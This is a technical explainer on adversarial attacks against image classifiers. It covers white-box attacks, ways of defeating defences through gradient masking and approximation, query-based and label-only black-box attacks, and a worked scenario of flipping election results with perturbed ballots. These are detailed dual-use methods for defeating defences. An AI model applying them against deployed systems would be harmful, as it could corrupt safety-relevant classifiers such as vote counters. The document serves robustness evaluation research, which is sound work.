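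A failed attack gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance. In the augmented Lagrangian study, the full Carlini and Wagner search had an average success rate of 40% on MNIST. This is a geometric mean over four models, and one of them accounts for the low figure. The search succeeded on more than 99% of the images for three models, but on only 2.6% for the fourth, which its developers had trained with a certified defence called CROWN-IBP. The ordinary average would be 75%.

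That model was not robust to small L2 perturbations. The decoupled attack succeeded on 99.3% of the images in 1,000 steps, with a median distance of 0.97. The augmented Lagrangian attack succeeded on all of them, with a median of 1.26. Carlini and Wagner's attack alone would have made the most vulnerable of the four models look by far the most robust.

Raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 steps for each c did not reveal the mistake, as the success rate rose only from 2.61% to 2.63%, or two more images out of 10,000. Pintor and colleagues suggest that some robust models have noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images, which could hinder the first steps of an attack. This might explain the failure, since the attack starts from the same place for all nine values of c. If so, trying a different kind of attack is more useful than running the same one for longer.

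An attack can succeed on nearly 100% of images and still find distances well above the minimum. On another of the four models, trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, the full search succeeded on 99.97% of the images with a median distance of 2.28. The augmented Lagrangian attack reduced the median distance to 1.55.

Using several attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each image gives a tighter upper bound on the minimum perturbation size. In the study of the decoupled attack, the mean L2 distance on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues was 2.08 with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.84 with the decoupled attack. Taking the smallest perturbation from these two attacks and DeepFool lowered the mean to 1.69.

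Scionis and colleagues build such combinations systematically. They start with a large pool of minimum-norm attacks and repeatedly give more queries to whichever attack raises the average optimality score most per added query. Some attacks get only 100 to 200 queries, because running them longer rarely shrinks the perturbation.

They compared these combinations with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed sequence of four attacks, on 13 defended models that they had not used to choose the attacks. With 4,000 queries per image, the L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. The L1 combination did so on 8 models with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. The L∞ combination did so on 10 models.

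In the same study, Scionis and colleagues changed the L2 limit that a standard benchmark uses for CIFAR-10, and 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. They rank defences by the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size instead of by accuracy at a single limit. That curve is still an upper bound, so a new attack that finds shorter perturbations could lower it and change the ranking.

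## Why the attack needs the model's parameters

Only the loss term in the weighted sum depends on the model. Anyone with the original and changed images can compute the gradient of the squared distance between them. Cinà and colleagues write the loss as L(x + δ, y; θ), where θ is the model's parameters, and the distance as ‖δ‖ₚ. To lower the loss, the attacker has to know how each pixel affects the logits, which depends on the model's weights.

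### Backpropagating to the input

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. It therefore acts as a switch, with a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. In a network with k layers of weights, the gradient of the targeted margin is

∇m = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ … Dₖ₋₁ Wₖᵀ (eᵢ − eₜ)

Wⱼ is the weight matrix of layer j. Dⱼ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in that layer that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The vector eᵢ − eₜ selects the difference between the strongest other class i and the target t. The forward pass determines which units are on, and the backward pass multiplies the formula out from right to left, one layer at a time.

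Here is a network with two pixels and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

m = h₁ − 2h₂

For the image x = (0.6, 0.4), the first unit outputs 0.8. The second unit's weighted sum is −0.2, so it is off, and the margin is 0.8. The backward pass starts with the output weights (1, −2) and sets the second to zero because that unit is off. It then multiplies by the first layer's weights:

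∇m = 1 · (2, −1) + 0 · (−1, 1) = (2, −1)

This gradient has length 2.236. If the margin were linear, the attacker would reach the boundary by moving 0.8/2.236 = 0.358 in the opposite direction. But after a distance of 0.149 the second unit switches on, and the gradient becomes

(2, −1) − 2 · (−1, 1) = (4, −3)

The second gradient has length 5, so the margin now falls more than twice as fast, and the path meets the boundary at a distance of 0.244. An attacker who relied on the first gradient alone would go almost 50% too far. The closest adversarial example is slightly nearer, at a distance of 0.24 in the direction opposite the second gradient, where δ = (−0.192, 0.144).

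The switch also affects how large the trade-off constant c must be. With the squared distance and the hinge loss, the closest adversarial example is a local minimum of the weighted sum once c exceeds 0.096. However, an optimiser that starts at the original image and takes small steps gets past the switch only if c is above 0.133. With c = 0.1, the optimiser stops at δ = (−0.1, 0.05), where the margin is still 0.55, even though the sum is lower at the adversarial example.

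The second unit's weights do not appear in the gradient at the original image, but they help determine where the boundary lies. The attacker discovers their effect only by recomputing the gradient further along the path. In a deep network, many units switch on and off as the image changes, so a gradient is accurate only near the point where the attacker computed it. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner allowed the attack to compute up to 200,000 gradients for one image and target.

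The model's output at one point does not determine the gradient there either. If the first unit were ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂), the margin at (0.6, 0.4) would still be 0.8, but brightening the second pixel would raise the margin instead of lowering it. An attacker without the weights would have to query the model with other inputs to tell these two networks apart.

### What the attacker has to know

To compute exact gradients, the attacker needs:

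- the architecture, meaning the layers and how they connect
- all the weights and biases
- any preprocessing between the image and the network
- the logits, or some other output from which to compute the loss

Other information about the model matters less to the attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list the training algorithm and the training data among the things a developer might keep secret, but neither appears in the formula for the gradient. If the model makes random choices when it classifies an image, the attacker needs to know the distribution of those choices but not their outcomes.

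An attacker who has the weights normally has the logits too. If a program returns only probabilities, the attacker can still recover differences between logits, since log Fᵢ − log Fⱼ = Zᵢ − Zⱼ. This works unless the program has rounded one of the probabilities to zero.

Preprocessing is easier to overlook. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot, then perturbed images of blank bubbles to make the classifiers read them as marked. With changes of at most 16/255 per pixel, the digital images fooled a small convolutional network every time. After printing, scanning and a denoising step, none of them did. The attack had used only the classifier's weights, so its gradients did not account for the denoiser or the printer. The same procedure still fooled a linear classifier on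 every bubble, so an incomplete gradient can sometimes be enough.

### Who has white-box access

Developers have white-box access to their own models and can give it to auditors. Anyone who downloads a model with open weights has it too. In late 2026, many capable models that process images have open weights, although the leading companies keep the weights of their strongest models private.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two open models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. They used projected gradient descent with a fixed perturbation budget rather than a penalty method, but both methods need white-box access. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on the original images but lost less accuracy under attack.

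Most published uses of Carlini and Wagner's attack are tests that researchers run on their own models. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) applied the L2 version to small image classifiers they had trained. The classifiers use differential attention, which computes two maps of where the model should focus and subtracts λ times the second from the first. If the two maps have gradients of equal length and λ is 0.8, the gradient of the difference is 1.8 times as long as either one when they point in opposite directions, and 0.2 times as long when they point the same way. Because they had the weights, Takahashi and colleagues could measure these directions, and they found that opposite directions were common. A longer gradient means that a small perturbation has a larger effect. However, the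 L2 attack required larger perturbations to succeed on every image when the network had more of these layers.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. The model looks at CT scans of a plastic test object and predicts where a person would see a faint insert and how confidently. It is meant to help hospitals choose scanner settings that keep the radiation dose low. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack changed the confidence class in 52% of cases and disrupted the location in 55%. Adversarial training on the classification task lowered the success rate to 7%, and training on both tasks lowered it to 13%.

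This model outputs a single number between 0 and 1, which Balli and colleagues divide into four classes. Because it has no ordinary logits, they had to construct substitute scores, which they call pseudo-logits, from that number to run the attack. So even with full access to the weights, they still had to choose a loss.

Regulation may make some systems more open. Mahmood and colleagues point out that version 2.0 of the US voluntary guidelines for voting systems requires vendors to publish how their machines classify a mark, and argue that this makes white-box attacks realistic. But a description of the method need not include the weights. At the time of their study, no manufacturer had a system certified under version 2.0, so the researchers attacked common types of classifier instead of one from a real voting machine.

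### Defensive distillation

An attacker can have all the parameters and still get no useful gradient. The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which changes the softmax function by dividing every logit by a constant T, the temperature:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)

The developer first trains a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The developer then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 when using it.

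During training, the network's logits become about T times larger, which offsets the division by T, and they stay large when T returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the absolute logits, which averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

Suppose the correct class leads another by 5 in the ordinary network. The other class then has a probability of about 0.007. If the lead becomes 500, the probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero.

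The original tests of the defence used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack with probabilities. On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack also failed, because the gradient was zero and the optimiser stopped.

For a targeted attack with cross-entropy, this failure comes partly from how the program computes the gradient. The exact gradient is not zero at the original image, but a program that first computes Fₜ and rounds it to zero can no longer recover that gradient. Carlini and Wagner note that an attacker can fix this by dividing the logits by T again before the softmax or by using a loss based on the logits. L-BFGS works with either fix.

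Their own attacks use logits and succeeded on every image. The table gives the average distances for random targets.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. That conclusion is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation increased the L2 and L∞ distances by about 80%. The perturbations were still small, and the defence was far weaker than one would expect from the earlier attack success rate of 0.5%.

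Some failures have causes other than rounding. The saliency map attack also fails when it uses logits, because it treats changes in all logits as equally important, even those for classes the model has no chance of predicting. Distillation enlarges the changes in these irrelevant logits. The fast gradient sign method still fails after the logits are divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

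#### Zero gradients without a defence

The ballot classifiers had the same problem, although nobody had tried to defend them. Mahmood and colleagues attribute it to the models' extreme confidence on an easy two-class task. For one image, a network's logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which gave the second class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The software treated this as zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy vanished. A similar image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave a second-class probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, and the gradient was nonzero.

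One network, a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, had a first gradient of exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles tested. With cross-entropy as the loss, the automatic-step version of projected gradient descent left the network's accuracy at 100% even when every pixel could take any value. Using the difference between the two logits instead reduced accuracy to zero at the same perturbation limit. Random starting points are a less reliable remedy, because the gradient can vanish again after the first step.

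### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that deprive an attacker of useful gradients. They distinguish three kinds and give a different way to overcome each.

#### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, either because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative or because of numerical problems. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in the pixel usually does not change the code, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

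The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the defence g changes the image only slightly, the approximation can be the identity function:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

Suppose the small network above first rounded every pixel to one decimal place. For the image (0.62, 0.38), the exact gradient would be zero, because rounding removes small changes. With BPDA, the attacker runs the network on the rounded image (0.6, 0.4) and backpropagates as if the rounding had not happened, which again gives the gradient (2, −1).

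The approximate gradient contains errors, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the approximation in the forward pass as well is much less effective and sometimes fails, because the attacker is then optimising against a different model.

#### Stochastic gradients

Some defences change the image or the network at random each time they classify. A gradient from one random draw may be misleading for the next. The attacker can instead minimise the average loss over the random transformations t, a method called expectation over transformation. It relies on the identity

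∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

In practice, the attacker averages the gradients from several draws at each step. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off units in the network. The defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero under an L∞ limit of 0.031.

#### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Other defences run a long loop of computations before classifying, and backpropagation through the loop multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 100 steps scaled the gradient by 0.9, it would shrink to about 0.00003 of its original size. With a factor of 1.1, it would grow almost 14,000-fold.

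Here the attacker can write the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the defence g leaves h(z) unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then optimises z without differentiating through the loop. BPDA can also help by replacing the whole loop with the identity in the backward pass.

#### How many defences failed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The adapted attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The table shows four of the seven.

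| Defence | Method | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | encodes each pixel as ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | compress the image or rebuild it from clean patches, for example | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
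| PixelDefend | replaces the image with a similar, more probable one | 46% | 9% |

The paper that introduced random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Thermometer encoding seems to have made the model less robust, since adversarial training without it kept 47% accuracy at the same perturbation limit. This is probably because the model with the encoding was trained against a weak attack and so did not learn to resist a stronger one.

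The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST image with the closest one a generative model can produce. The attack fooled it on 45% of images. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of either below what its developers had claimed.

#### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

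- A single gradient step works better than many steps.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the attack finds none.
- A larger limit does not raise the success rate.

The ballot study shows the third and fifth. Another of its networks had zero accuracy under the cross-entropy attack at a limit of 64/255, but 45% at 255/255. A model's true accuracy under attack cannot rise as the limit increases.

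In the CT study, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 7% of images after adversarial training on classification, probably more because the attack worked poorly than because the model was robust. The attack has no limit on the size of the perturbation, yet a single fast gradient step of size 0.1 still succeeded on about 60% of images. Adversarial perturbations must therefore have existed for many of the images on which Carlini and Wagner's attack failed. The pseudo-logits may have given it poor gradients, or the search may have been too short. Balli and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy and take the 7% as confirmation that the model became much more robust. The fast gradient results do support an improvement for small perturbations.

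### What later evaluations found

The pattern continued after 2018. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. One study in 2020 broke thirteen, and another in 2022 broke nine. These results show that a developer's own tests are weak evidence that a defence works, but they do not give a failure rate, because the defences were not randomly sampled.

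Much of the recent work concerns purification, in which a second model cleans the image before the classifier sees it. Diffusion models are popular for this because they can remove noise in many small steps. An exact gradient has to pass through all these steps, and ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of each one, which takes a lot of memory. Evaluators have therefore often approximated the gradient.

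*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that BPDA with the identity in place of the purifier works fairly well against blurring filters and JPEG compression, which leave most of an image unchanged. Diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably, so the identity approximates them poorly and the attack becomes much weaker.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an earlier evaluation in which researchers concluded that the robustness of diffusion-based purification defences had been overestimated. They measured a robust accuracy of about 46.84% when the attack used full gradients, averaged over the defence's random choices. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) makes such tests more practical by computing the exact gradient using memory that does not grow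 with the number of purification steps.

An evaluator can also lose part of the gradient by accident. *TARO* (2026) examines CLIPure, a defence that purifies an image by running its own optimisation. If the evaluator's software does not track how that optimisation's steps depend on the input, the attack receives only part of the gradient. The defence then looks robust because the gradient is incomplete, and restoring the missing part gives a stricter test.

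Some defences resist attacks even when the attacker has accurate gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One defence, Hyperprior, withstood attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and attacks with substitute gradients, a clear case of gradient masking. Another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, remained robust to all of these. Attacks with its true gradients were the most effective or close to it, as expected when gradients are informative. At the largest perturbation limit, 16/255, a substitute gradient sometimes worked better, so even this defence may hide some gradient information.

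### The case for testing with full access

An attacker with white-box access can do everything a black-box attacker can, and can also compute gradients. A defence that withstands every white-box attack is therefore safe against attackers who know less. Athalye and colleagues add that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because a model is no more robust if finding the same perturbation takes ten seconds instead of one.

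Secrecy is a weak substitute for robustness because a developer cannot be sure how long it will last. Carlini and Wagner call full access to the model a conservative and realistic assumption, since an attacker who can only query a model may be able to train a substitute and attack that instead. Athalye and colleagues accept that a developer may keep some details secret, but think any convincing test should at least tell the attacker the architecture and training algorithm and allow queries to the model.

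Testing the worst case is particularly important where a few errors can do damage. Mahmood and colleagues consider an election with two candidates, a margin of 2% and 12% of ballots blank in that race. The vote shares they give do not quite add up, but 45% and 43% fit this description. Suppose a printer puts a perturbed bubble for the losing candidate on every ballot and the machine misreads 10% of them as marked. The loser gains 1.2 points from blank ballots and reaches 44.2%. On 10% of the winner's ballots, the machine now detects two marks. If 30% of those voters submit their ballots anyway, the winner falls to 43.65% and loses, even though the classifier reads 90% of the perturbed bubbles correctly.

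The main objection to white-box testing is that few real attackers have the weights, so it can exaggerate the danger. The ballot experiments show that printing and scanning can defeat an attack even when the attacker does have them. The weights are also not always necessary. Carlini and colleagues note that searches without gradients can break many defences, although white-box attacks often do better. A successful white-box attack proves that a small adversarial perturbation exists for the model as tested. Separate experiments are needed to test whether an outsider could find that perturbation and whether it would still work by the time it reached the real system.

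## Attacking without the parameters

An optimiser such as Adam can use any reasonably accurate gradient, however it was obtained. With the parameters, computing the derivatives for all the pixels takes only one forward and one backward pass. An attacker without them can estimate the gradient by querying the model with slightly different images, or compute it on a substitute model and hope that the resulting perturbation also fools the real one.

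### Measuring a gradient with queries

The finite-difference method estimates a derivative by moving one pixel slightly up and slightly down:

ĝᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

The vector eᵢ has a 1 for pixel i and zeros elsewhere, and h is a small step. Only the loss term needs queries.

The earlier network has two pixels and two hidden units. At the image (0.6, 0.4), with h = 0.0001, raising and then lowering the first pixel by h gives margins of 0.8002 and 0.7998, so its derivative is 0.0004/0.0002 = 2. Doing the same to the second pixel gives 0.7999 and 0.8001, so its derivative is −1. These four queries give the same gradient, (2, −1), as backpropagation.

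Estimating a full gradient takes two queries per input value. An image for Inception v3 has 268,203 values, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculate in *ZOO*. At 10 milliseconds each, these would take about an hour and a half. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) mentions a commercial image classifier that cost $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, one gradient would cost about $1,280. Carlini's full search can use 90,000 gradients, which would take 48 billion queries.

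### ZOO: the penalised attack with estimated gradients

Chen and colleagues, who also developed the elastic-net attack, kept Carlini and Wagner's objective but changed the loss and the optimiser. The name ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimisation, meaning optimisation that uses only the values of a function and not its derivatives. Their loss replaces the logits with the logarithms of the probabilities:

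f(x + δ) = max(max{log F(x + δ)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − log F(x + δ)ₜ, −κ)

The logarithm is meant to keep one dominant class from swamping the others. Because differences between log-probabilities equal differences between logits, the loss is the same as Carlini and Wagner's if the model returns precise probabilities.

ZOO as tested also needs a model that accepts unrounded pixel values. Its step, h = 0.0001, is about a fortieth of one level in an ordinary 8-bit image. If an attacker had to upload 8-bit images, rounding would usually make the two queries for a pixel identical, and the estimated derivative would be zero.

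To avoid paying for a full gradient at every step, ZOO picks 128 input values at random, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries, and updates only those values with Adam. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which divides each derivative by an estimate of the curvature:

(f(x + h·eᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·eᵢ)) / h²

This needs only one extra query, f(x), which all the coordinates share. Adam was still faster in most tests and found smaller perturbations in nearly all of them.

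The table compares ZOO using Adam with the white-box attack by success rate, mean L2 distance and average time per attack.

| Test | White-box | ZOO |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100%, 1.48, 0.48 min | 100%, 1.50, 1.38 min |
| MNIST, targeted | 100%, 2.01, 0.53 min | 98.9%, 1.99, 1.62 min |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100%, 0.180, 0.20 min | 100%, 0.200, 3.43 min |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100%, 0.380, 0.16 min | 96.8%, 0.399, 3.95 min |

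On these small images, estimated gradients are almost as good as exact ones. ZOO's mean distance for targeted MNIST attacks is slightly shorter than the white-box attack's, but it leaves out the 1.1% of attacks that failed, which were probably among the hardest. The white-box attack also had only 1,000 iterations per value of c, a tenth of Carlini's default.

Chen and colleagues ran the target model on their own graphics card, so the running times understate how demanding ZOO is. With 3,000 iterations for each of up to nine values of c, an attack on one MNIST image could use 6.9 million queries, although early stopping reduced this.

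#### Making it work on ImageNet

For large images, Chen and colleagues added several shortcuts:

- They optimise a small perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge it to the size of the image, which reduces the number of variables from 268,203 to 3,072.
- If progress stalls, they switch to a finer grid of 64 by 64 and later 128 by 128 pixels.
- On the finer grids, they choose pixels more often in regions where the perturbation is already changing a lot. These regions tend to lie near the main object.
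- When the attack first succeeds, they reset Adam's averages. Otherwise the old gradients of the loss delay the reduction in distance, as in the earlier linear example with a large c.

In untargeted attacks on 150 images, ZOO used only the coarsest grid, a fixed c of 10 and 1,500 iterations, which took about 20 minutes per image. It succeeded on 88.9% of the images with a mean L2 distance of 1.20, while the white-box attack succeeded on all of them with a mean of 0.37. Each ZOO attack used at most 384,000 queries, fewer than it would have needed to estimate one full gradient.

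They tried a targeted attack on only one ImageNet image, a picture of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed. The target was "grand piano", which Inception v3 initially gave a probability of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227 and reached an L2 distance of 3.43 after 20,000 iterations, which took about 5.1 million queries and more than four hours. It failed without the finer grids. Choosing pixels at random delayed the first success to iteration 17,403, while leaving out the reset increased the final L2 distance by only 1.6%.

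### Random directions instead of single pixels

A pair of queries can also measure the slope along a direction that changes every pixel. Ilyas and colleagues draw n random vectors u from a normal distribution and combine the slopes:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σⱼ (P(x + σuⱼ) − P(x − σuⱼ)) · uⱼ

P is the probability of the target class and σ sets the size of the change. The estimate moves towards u if the probability rises along u, and away from u if it falls. For small σ, the estimate points along the true gradient on average.

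A single gradient estimate is very noisy. With n directions and p input values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is about √(n/p) when n is much smaller than p. For 50 directions on Inception v3, the cosine is about 0.014, which is an angle of more than 89 degrees. Over many steps, the noise tends to cancel because it differs from one step to the next, while the small component along the gradient accumulates.

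Ilyas and colleagues used these estimates in projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit of 0.05 on the perturbation, not in a penalised attack. They made targeted attacks on Inception v3 with three levels of information.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All the probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

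When the attacker can see only the top class and its probability, the attack starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the target label. When the attacker can see only the label, Ilyas and colleagues add random noise to the current image many times and use the share of noisy copies that the model classifies as the target in place of the missing probability. Each estimate of that share takes many queries.

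They describe the first method as 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than ZOO, but the comparison does not account for perturbation size, and an attacker who accepts a larger perturbation can stop much sooner. An L∞ limit of 0.05 permits an L2 distance of up to 25.9 on Inception v3, while ZOO reduced the perturbation of its difficult bagel image to 3.43.

Later score-based attacks often don't estimate a gradient. Square Attack, for example, changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the loss falls. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) lists failure rates of at most 0.3% for its untargeted attacks on ImageNet, with an average of about 197 queries where the rate was 0.3%. The loss has changed less than the search method. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) still describes the typical score-based attack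 as minimising a margin, now computed from the output scores.

### When only the label is visible

A label gives no gradient while the image is well inside one class. On the decision boundary, however, some small changes alter the label and others do not, so the answers show which way the boundary faces. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes an attack that uses this fact by repeating four steps:

1. Start from an image that already has a wrong label, and use binary search to move it towards the original until it is just on the wrong side of the boundary.
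2. Add many small random changes and query the model on each. Add up the directions that give a wrong label and subtract those that do not.
3. Move the image along the resulting direction, halving the step until the label is still wrong.
4. Return to the boundary with another binary search.

In the linear example with the margin 2 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, the point (0.5, 0.125) lies on the boundary but is further from the original than necessary. Small steps to the right and upwards succeed, while steps to the left and downwards fail. Adding the successful directions and subtracting the failed ones gives (2, 2), which is about 8 degrees away from the best direction, (3, 4). With many random directions instead of these four, the result approaches the direction of (3, 4).

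The attack starts with 100 random changes per estimate and uses more in later rounds. The table gives the median L2 distance after different numbers of queries.

| Test | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| MNIST, targeted | 3.26 | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
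| ImageNet, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks using 20,000 labels achieve distances similar to those of white-box attacks, although the networks differ between studies. Targeted attacks on ImageNet are much harder. Their median distance of 10.95 is more than ten times the average of 0.96 that Carlini and Wagner reported for random targets on Inception v3.

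#### Newer attacks need fewer queries

Untargeted label-only attacks with a generous budget no longer need thousands of queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still gives that figure for label-only attacks, contrasting them with score-based attacks, which can succeed with dozens. The label-only attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moves every pixel up or down by the same amount r, so the attacker only has to choose the signs. It builds the first pattern of signs from the frequencies present in the image, without any queries. It then flips the signs of whole patches and keeps the flips that reduce the r needed to change the label.

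The table gives the success rates of attacks on a ResNet-50 network, using 200 ImageNet images and an L∞ perturbation limit of 0.05. RayS and ADBA are two earlier attacks that also search over signs.

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
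| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a limit of 3,000 queries, the new attack already succeeded on every image, with a median of 39 and a mean of 180. It also worked on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, succeeding on 78.5% of images within 1,000 queries and on all of them within 40,000, although a few images were much harder. Liu and colleagues report that it typically needed 10 to 20 queries on four commercial image-labelling services, compared with tens or hundreds for ADBA.

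The figures for HopSkipJump look too low. The paper that introduced it reports a median L∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, also on ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet. More than half of those attacks would therefore have succeeded at a limit of 0.05, compared with 21% in the newer comparison. Different images seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the newer comparison may have used poor settings for HopSkipJump.

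A low query count also does not mean a small perturbation. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 19.4. An attacker who wants the closest adversarial example still needs thousands of queries, and recent work has lowered the distances reached with them:

- *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes a momentum-based search on a grid of 56 by 56 pixels. After 20,000 queries in targeted attacks on a Swin Transformer, its mean L2 distance was 3.79, compared with 12.75 for HopSkipJump.
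- Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, search in the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. They decode the original and the changed code and add only the difference to the original image, so most reconstruction errors cancel. On a ResNet-50 that classifies scenes, 10,000 queries gave a mean targeted distance of 10.2, compared with 28.4 for HopSkipJump.

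Targeted attacks with only a few thousand queries also have difficulty finding any direction that leads to the target class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested directions given by the signs of the difference between the original image and another image, following each direction across the whole pixel range. On ImageNet, this reached the target class in 10.1% of cases when the other image belonged to that class and in 0.5% when it did not. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the figures were 38.7% and 21.5%. Their attack therefore creates many varied candidates from images of the target class and tests each with a single query before refining one. It had the highest success rate of the six attacks they compared at every budget from 500 to 5,000 queries.

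### Why the smallest perturbation transfers badly

An attacker with a substitute model can run the ordinary white-box attack on it and send only the resulting adversarial example to the target. The attack succeeds if the example transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. A minimum-norm attack is badly suited to transfer because it stops just past the substitute's decision boundary, and the target's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place.

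Suppose the substitute has the linear margin 2 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, so its closest adversarial example is at δ = (0.24, 0.32). The table shows three possible target models, each with its closest adversarial example also at a distance of 0.4 but in a different direction from the substitute's. The third column gives the perturbation length needed to fool the target when the attacker moves in the substitute's best direction, and the last gives the κ that produces this length on the substitute.

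| Target's margin | Angle between the gradients | Length needed | κ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − 4δ₁ − 3δ₂ | 16° | 0.417 | 0.08 |
| 2 − 5δ₁ | 53° | 0.667 | 1.33 |
| 2 − 4δ₁ + 3δ₂ | 90° | none is enough | none is enough |

The minimal perturbation fails on all three targets, even on the first, where it leaves a margin of only 0.08. Raising κ, the lead that the target class must reach on the substitute, overcomes moderate differences between the models but cannot help when their gradients are perpendicular.

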